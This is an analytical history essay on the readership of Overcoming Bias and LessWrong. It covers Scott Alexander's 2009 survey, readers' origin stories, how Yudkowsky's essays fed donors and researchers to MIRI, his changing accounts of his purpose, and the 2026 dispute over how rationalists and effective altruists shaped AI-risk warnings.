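One question tested how well people could judge their own accuracy, a skill the essays were supposed to teach. Alexander asked when Edison patented the light bulb, and how confident people were that their answer was within five years of the correct date. Their average confidence was 27%, and 30% of them were that close. The people in the experiments Yudkowsky had described in 2006 showed far more overconfidence. But this is a single question, and Alexander suspected that the several people who gave the exact year with complete confidence might have looked it up.

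The survey's main weakness is that people chose whether to take it. The 166 respondents spent an average of 31 minutes a day on LessWrong, while a typical visitor to Overcoming Bias opened about two pages and left. Even if the respondents were typical of LessWrong's regular users, we can learn very little from them about the thousands of people who visited Overcoming Bias.

### Five women

The number of women is too small for the exact percentage to mean much. If the 166 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The imbalance was real, though, and older than LessWrong. In March 2007 a reader complained to Hanson that only one of the blog's 34 contributors was a woman, and said this was a problem even if it resulted from who chose to join. One in 34 is also 3%, so LessWrong's voting and karma cannot have caused the imbalance, though they may have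 helped preserve it.

Alexander's results restarted the discussion. A woman wrote that she had known she was in a minority but had not realised how tiny it was. She could see intuitively why the site might not appeal to some women, but found it hard to say what should change. She guessed the imbalance largely perpetuated itself, and thought the women already there might begin by writing more posts. She would have liked to write one on some aspect of feminism, but did not feel brave or knowledgeable enough.

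Her last remark is probably more informative than her theory. An almost entirely male audience voted on every post, and she could expect to lose points for writing about feminism. In the same discussion, a commenter had noticed that a third of the respondents were single and looking, and brought up well-known seduction techniques. A woman who read this could reasonably have concluded that his comment was not meant for women.

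A simpler explanation is that the site recruited from programmers' forums, economics blogs and transhumanist mailing lists, which probably all had far more men than women. When Alexander repeated the survey in 2011, 1,090 people answered and 8.4% were women. More women may have joined by then. The larger survey may also have reached more people who read without posting, since only 519 respondents reported having any karma.

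### Origin stories

At a meetup of Overcoming Bias readers in early 2009, Yudkowsky broke an awkward silence by asking everyone what had first made them want to be rational. This worked so well that he asked all the blog's readers the same question on 25 February, in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*. He jokingly answered that he had dug up a silver amulet inscribed with Bayes' theorem. The post has more than 400 comments, some written years later.

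Religion comes up constantly. One man's Christian grandfather gave him a book that claimed to prove the Bible scientifically. He looked at the closed cover, afraid the book might be right, and decided he would rather know. Another writer could not honestly say he believed in God at his synagogue's confirmation ceremony, so he read a poem instead. When he stayed away from services the following year, his grandparents did too, and the family discovered that none of them believed and each had been attending for the sake of the others.

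Other stories have nothing to do with God. One person had given up eggs as a child to spare the chicks, later supported abortion rights, and noticed that his reasons for the two conflicted. He wondered whether he was just believing what he wanted to believe. A veteran who had led an infantry team in the invasion of Iraq began to question his politics while addicted to opiates. Someone else had baffled a second-grade class with a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

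Yudkowsky noticed that many people's answer was finding Overcoming Bias, and he asked them which post had done it. The George Mason student's reply is the most useful because it shows how the essays influenced him one after another. He had grown up in a church which taught that belief rests on assumptions that evidence cannot affect. "How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3" persuaded him that belief does depend on evidence. "The Bottom Line" made him see that he had been starting from his conclusion and looking for arguments to support it. Only then could he take seriously an essay on religion that he had earlier dismissed as missing the point. He also credited his training in statistics, his gay friends and his disgust at bad arguments, and wrote that such changes never have one true cause.

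None of the nine stories at the top of the thread begins with AI. But Yudkowsky had asked about rationality, so someone who came to the blog through an interest in the Singularity might have left that out.

### New readers and old transhumanists

Cryonics sign-ups are a good test of how much of the audience came from the older transhumanist world. Three of the people who took Alexander's survey had signed up. In his notice of December 2007, Yudkowsky recalled a transhumanist gathering where a visiting member of Congress asked how many people had signed up for cryonics. Many raised their hands, more than when the visitor asked who could name their own representative.

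Many respondents were young, so some may not have been able to afford cryonics. But their youth also suggests a new audience. Someone aged 25 in 2009 was about 16 when SL4 was getting started, and a quarter of the respondents were younger than 22. On average, they had been reading Overcoming Bias or LessWrong for just under 14 months, so a typical respondent arrived in the spring of 2008, well after the daily essays had begun. Some could have been transhumanists before that, but few can have spent many years on the old mailing lists.

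The ideas had spread further than the membership. Ninety-nine people were still considering cryonics, and more than two-thirds of those surveyed had a view on whose version of the Singularity was right. Alexander found that people who had been on the site longest and read the most were more likely to believe in cryonics and many-worlds, and he took this as a sign that the essays had persuaded them. He found no such pattern for belief in God or aliens. Persuasion is a reasonable explanation, but the earliest readers may have included more people who already held these views, and those who found them ridiculous may have left. To tell these explanations apart, Alexander would also have had to survey the same people before they started reading.

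## What the audience gave to AI risk work, and how the purpose was later described

In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers worked with the Singularity Institute in a house in Santa Clara, California. Anna Salamon had posted a call on the site for volunteers and interns in late April, so some of them had probably answered it.

Fifteen people was a tiny part of an audience that had loaded a quarter of a million pages a month, but it was a lot for the institute, which had taken nearly four years to find a second researcher and in 2004 had been collecting money for one person's living expenses. LessWrong had also been open to readers' posts for only a few months. But a summer in a shared house is a trial for both sides, and the number doesn't show how many of the 15 were any good at the research or stayed with it.

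### The donors of 2013

The institute's fundraising drive in the summer of 2004 raised $35,000. In the year to the end of February 2014 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), received about $1.66 million in gifts, going by the amounts listed in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014).

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first encountered it. About 35 people answered. Twenty-one had come through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction he began publishing in 2010, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic.

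Yudkowsky's writing thus accounts for about 25 of 35 first contacts, or 71%. The review doesn't report how many people MIRI asked. If it asked 50, and the 15 who didn't answer had all come by other routes, the share would fall to half. The figures also don't separate his essays on reasoning from those on AI, which made up about half of what he wrote in the winter of 2008–09.

Three people gave a little over half of the year's total donations: the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb ($525,000), the investor Peter Thiel ($250,000) and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype ($100,000). If none of the three came through the essays, the essays brought in most of the donors who answered but less than half of the money.

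MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with the ideas or communities around applied rationality, AI risk, existential risk or effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. It planned to keep directing new contacts to those communities instead of pressing them for donations at once. This is good evidence that MIRI deliberately used the rationality community to bring in funding for AI work. But MIRI described the policy in 2014, when it already knew who its donors were, and it may not have had any such plan when Yudkowsky began blogging.

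One of the essays, "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", also led a reader to announce a donation publicly, though it doesn't explain why the reader gave. The essay is about donors who keep quiet while objectors speak up. In *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, the reader announced a donation of $5,000, which other supporters would match three to one because it came from a new large donor, for a total of $20,000.

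### How one donor decided

An anonymous supporter explains their donation in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014). The donor first learned of the problem of AI from Yudkowsky's writing. Discussions on LessWrong then persuaded them that Friendly AI was more pressing than the causes they had cared about before. They also looked at MIRI's papers and blog, but largely to check a decision they had nearly made. After four months of thought, a summer matching drive prompted them to give.

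One of the biggest reasons for the donor's trust was the institute's response to a critic. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a long critique suggesting, among other things, that an AI could be a tool that gives people advice instead of acting on its own. The donor thought several of his objections were plainly foolish, and Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, later rejected them for similar reasons. The same thing happened many times with other critics. The donor decided that most objectors had fallen into an "inferential gap", meaning that they had not followed every step of the argument.

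A poor objection from an able critic is some evidence for the position they criticize. But Yudkowsky's essays had also taught readers about inferential gaps, so the donor had learned both the position and a reason to discount its critics from the same author. Someone who attributes every objection to an inferential gap will be equally confident whether the objections are good or bad. Yudkowsky had criticized the same fault in a student who says "heat conduction" whatever the metal plate feels like. The donor saw this danger and wrote that dismissing very smart people so quickly "raised some red flags". After the four months, the donor had more respect for the opposing views but reached the same conclusion.

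### Readers who took jobs

In early 2014, MIRI had three full-time Friendly AI researchers. About 25 people had done well at its workshops and wanted to come back. At a conference that year, Yudkowsky counted four such researchers in the world: himself, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A LessWrong user who found this hard to believe asked Muehlhauser, who added that the mathematician Paul Christiano might count as half of one. The user pointed out that LessWrong might have introduced all of them to the subject, and considered asking them whether it had.

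Patrick LaVictoire donated to MIRI before joining its staff. According to MIRI (2013), his donation completed its winter fundraising drive three weeks early, and he said the money came from his "altruism tip jar". His case shows that a supporter could become a researcher, but a donation doesn't show what first drew someone in.

Raymond Arnold, a web developer and game designer, discovered the rationalists as a young adult, has organised events for them since 2011 and now helps run LessWrong and its conference campus in Berkeley, according to Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. He calls his role that of a "village priest". In 2011 he tried out a winter ceremony called Secular Solstice on nineteen friends in a New York apartment. Nearly five hundred people attended the Berkeley ceremony in December 2025, which had a choir of 28. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that atheists should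 gather around a task and not imitate church services. Arnold's ceremony borrows heavily from church services, though by 2025 it was largely about the possible failure of the task.

Jacob Coxon's route is the best documented because he gave an interview about it. The essays influenced it less. As a schoolboy he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, then became involved with a group of rationalists in London who wanted to remake the British government. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to its rival Anthropic.

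Coxon worked there on pretraining rather than safety. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text and code and acquires most of its abilities. A friend tried to talk him out of the work because it could be dangerous for the world. He resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction. Anyone assessing what the community gave to AI risk work has to decide how to count his three years of making AI more capable.

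### What might have happened without the blog

How much the blog added depends on how many of these people would have found the cause anyway. Some probably would have, since the institute ran its Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012 and Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute before Overcoming Bias existed. If a third of the 25 donors who came through Yudkowsky's writing would have arrived by one of these routes, his writing added 16 or 17 donors, and if almost all of them would have, it added almost none. The answers to MIRI's question about first contact don't show how many would have.

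MIRI asked only donors, so its enquiry also missed readers the blog put off, like the one who gave up on Overcoming Bias in 2007 because the comments reminded him of a messianic cult. The enquiry may have missed some of the blog's benefits too, since some donors may have heard about MIRI from friends who read the essays.

Yudkowsky spent most of two years on the essays, time he might have spent on research. A LessWrong user complained that the old institute had produced only a few low-impact papers in a decade, and that donors had been more likely to pay for blog posts and fan fiction. Another replied that the Sequences were probably worth more than all but the best academic work. The essays may have displaced less than two years of research, since Yudkowsky said in a recorded answer to readers that he could not work productively on Friendly AI two days in a row.

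Comparing the institute before and after the blog gives a rough sense of the blog's effect. The institute grew slowly until 2006 and much faster later, but other things changed too. Michael Vassar became its president in early 2009, and by 2013 it had a few very rich donors. The blog probably made a large difference, since MIRI had such trouble raising money from people outside these communities, but nobody has the evidence to say how large.

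### Answers to readers, and an interview

Yudkowsky's explanation for writing the essays changed as the audience grew. In September 2007 he said that a daily deadline helped him write and that he wanted raw material for a book. By March 2009 he was describing the essays as an attempt to create people who could follow his argument about AI.

Late in 2009, LessWrong's readers submitted and voted on dozens of questions, and Yudkowsky filmed his answers. One reader asked whether an intelligent person's only two legitimate occupations were working directly on the Singularity or making as much money as possible on Wall Street and donating nearly all of it. Yudkowsky said yes, with some details to add, and asked why the rule should apply only to intelligent people. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said. He admitted that very few people could live that way and that he was not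 one of them.

He gave the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year, lives on $50,000 and gives away $450,000. If that person spent $100,000 instead, the gift would fall to $400,000, but other people might find the example easier to follow. Spending more would do more good if it attracted over 12.5% more people, since 450 divided by 400 is 1.125. He called the figures unrealistic and said no actual donor on Wall Street came close to them.

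In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", Yudkowsky had asked movements not to argue in public about which of them mattered most. Nine months later, in a recorded answer to a reader who asked him directly, he put his own cause first. He probably already held that opinion when he wrote the essay, but it was less visible there because the essay appealed to many causes. In the same recording, he guessed that his writing attracted people who, like him, were reflective and analytical but had trouble getting things done. If he was right, that limited what the audience could contribute.

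The mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011. Baez had thought of him as an AI researcher, but after seeing LessWrong he had the feeling that Yudkowsky was trying to start a community of people who wanted to become more rational, so he asked what Yudkowsky's goals were now. Yudkowsky replied that his long-term goals had not changed. He said he had spent several years "beating my head against the wall" trying to recruit others, and had then decided to teach them the basics they needed to understand his harder arguments.

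This repeats the account of March 2009 and adds a reason. Yudkowsky told Baez that saving the world through AI research could not compete with an imaginary "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless people understood ideas such as scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about larger numbers. By this account, the lesson about the drowning birds also prepared readers for an appeal on behalf of the institute. He had never said this so plainly while writing the essays. In his answer to Baez, he did not mention the other causes he had wanted to cooperate with in 2009.

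The lesson helps his case less than he implied. Suppose, with invented figures, that $3,000 given to a malaria charity saves one life, and that the same sum given to AI research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With seven billion people alive, the second gift saves 70 lives on average:

7,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 70

If the reduction is only one in a hundred billion, the gift saves 0.07 lives and the malaria charity is the better choice. A reader who has overcome scope insensitivity will do the multiplication, but still needs the probability, which most sceptics disputed.

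Yudkowsky also said that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. The donor enquiry later gave this some support, but he had less evidence in 2011, and in the filmed answers he had credited Vassar with enabling the institute to use more money.

In 2011 he planned to finish a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year and then return to his main work, the theory of machines that modify themselves. In this plan, the essays were something to complete before that work.

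### The faults he found in 2015

In his February 2015 preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, Yudkowsky lists five large mistakes in the essays. The worst was that he had taught theory without realising that the hard part was working out how to practise it. The next was that he had written to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", using impressive, abstract examples, when he should have helped readers with everyday life. He had also paid too much attention to belief and too little to action, organised the material badly, which Rob Bensinger's editing had partly fixed, and been rude about ideas he thought stupid.

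In the first two admissions, Yudkowsky largely accepts Scott Alexander's April 2009 complaint that the essays had little practical benefit. He had replied at the time that he designed his methods for problems like AI, and in the preface he counts that choice as a mistake. He had already conceded part of this in 2009, when he ended the series by admitting that nobody knew how to train students of rationality. By 2015 he thought he should have made such training the priority.

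By then the institute had tried to address the mistake by setting up the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. It made the centre a separate organisation by 2013, and some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality work moved their money there, as the institute had planned. Eight years after the preface, a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had fixed the mistake yet.

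His regret about rudeness was about the community as well as his writing. In 2009 he had thought that open contempt for something like homeopathy might be useful because it warned people that they would lose respect for believing it. By 2015 he took more seriously the risk of building groups that routinely mock outsiders' low-status views. He thought his readers had mostly avoided this, and he singled out Alexander for praise. One reader of the preface had been unable to recommend the original essays to Christian friends because they were so hostile to religion.

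The preface never mentions AI, except by referring to problems it does not name. In it, Yudkowsky says he was trying to pass on a valuable way of thinking that schools do not teach. Yet four years earlier he had told Baez that he taught the basics so that people could follow his arguments about AI. The two accounts are compatible if he wanted both things, as he had suggested in February 2009 when he wrote about pursuing a stated purpose wholeheartedly. Baez had also asked specifically about the AI work, while the preface introduced a book on reasoning to readers who might not care about AI. Quoting only one of these accounts gives a misleading picture of his motives.

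A short quotation from the preface can mislead. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who thinks Yudkowsky is often wrong quotes his remark that the essays helped "a surprising number of people a surprising amount" as evidence of his influence. The next sentence in the preface is more modest: "It didn't work reliably, but it worked sometimes."

### A way round disbelief

While Yudkowsky was still writing the essays, readers accused him of hiding his purpose. Some later critics accept that he stated it but object to his method. They argue that when people rejected his argument about AI, he changed how people judge arguments instead of improving the argument.

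One LessWrong user suspected that everything Yudkowsky did was "a means to an end". The user thought that anyone who read the whole site, wanted humanity to survive and still did not support the institute had either misunderstood it or shown that LessWrong had failed to convey its most important message. Another user linked to "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", in which Yudkowsky had described his own motive. The essay confirms that he wanted to create people who could understand his cause, but it contradicts the rest of the charge because he expected many of them to support other causes.

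The objection to the method has some merit. The essays taught readers to distrust their sense that an idea is absurd, to suspect that experts reason badly and to multiply small probabilities by large numbers. Each lesson is defensible, but each also removes a common reason for ignoring a warning about AI. The anonymous donor's story shows their combined effect. A course meant only to improve people's reasoning would probably have spent as much time on the opposite errors, such as giving too much weight to a vivid story about the end of the world.

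But the essays also helped readers question what they read, by teaching them to ask what a belief rules out and to be suspicious when they start from the conclusion. Tim Tyler, Shane Legg and Alexander all disagreed with Yudkowsky publicly on his own site, and he conceded a point to Alexander. The LessWrong user who thought the site had one essential message also wrote that people should listen to readers who had finished it and still disagreed.

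The best defence of the teaching is that people valued it for its own sake. Some donors had paid for the rationality work alone, and kept funding it after it left MIRI. In a comment under the preface, a 19-year-old engineering student thanked Yudkowsky for making him question much of what he had learned. Leslie (2025), writing from outside the community in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, calls rationalism "an admirable project in many ways" and approves of thinking about AI safety, but warns that people who push rationality too hard arrive at fantasy. None of this shows whether the essays make people reason better. Testing that would require comparing readers with similar people who had not read them.

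### Effective altruism and the quarrel of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and people viewed his warning more than a hundred million times within a day, according to Duncan. The origins of such warnings became a political issue. A White House memo obtained by Axios claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and placed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the movement's foundation. The economist Noah Smith quotes the memo on his blog, Noahpinion, and replies that the White House has the wrong group. He thinks its real targets are the rationalists, and that effective altruism is a largely separate movement that took up AI safety after its basic ideas were in place.

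The dates support Smith. Effective altruism goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not reduce our duty to save a life. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the organisations to GiveWell, which opened in 2007 to compare charities, and Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009 to encourage donations to fight global poverty. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for eight years, and the Singularity Institute had its 15 readers in Santa Clara. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) says the movement took shape even later, about 15 years ago.

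Smith also describes the rationalists as descendants of the Extropians, a group of futurists in the 1990s. That description fits Yudkowsky and his old mailing list better than it fits LessWrong's first users, whose median age in the 2009 survey was 25.

The two movements did later mix. In a survey of effective altruists who together gave over $5.23 million in 2013, LessWrong was one of the three most common ways respondents had first heard of the movement, along with friends and Giving What We Can. The survey's organisers warned that the sample might not represent the whole movement, but it suggests that many people went from LessWrong into effective altruism. Some of Yudkowsky's readers had evidently found a movement whose causes included poverty and the treatment of farm animals, as he had said in 2009 they might. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader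 carried by the Hindustan Times, says effective altruists "blended with" the online rationalists, which describes the later period better than the beginning.

Others treat rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists, who give great weight to the far future, as a single group. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* coined the term "REL nexus" for them. The label is convenient for describing who knows whom in 2026, but it is misleading as history because it lets a critic blame Singer's argument for the idea of an intelligence explosion, or Yudkowsky's essays for decisions made by charities he did not run.

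Duncan is hostile too, but he identifies the right community. He wants readers to judge the warnings by learning about the people who make them, and he calls Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story a "recruiting pipeline". MIRI's enquiry found that some recruits had come through the story, but only four of about 35 donors had, while 21 had come through the blog posts.

The origin of a warning can't show that it is false, as Talking Points Memo concedes after calling the popular versions of these philosophies absurd. But the origin can affect how much weight the warning deserves. If a hundred people learned to fear AI from the same essays, their agreement counts for much less than a hundred independent judgments. Some people giving warnings in 2026 had other evidence, though. Coxon had watched models go from struggling with arithmetic to doing serious mathematics while he worked on them, and The Economist's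 leader says many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists had described on their blogs years before.
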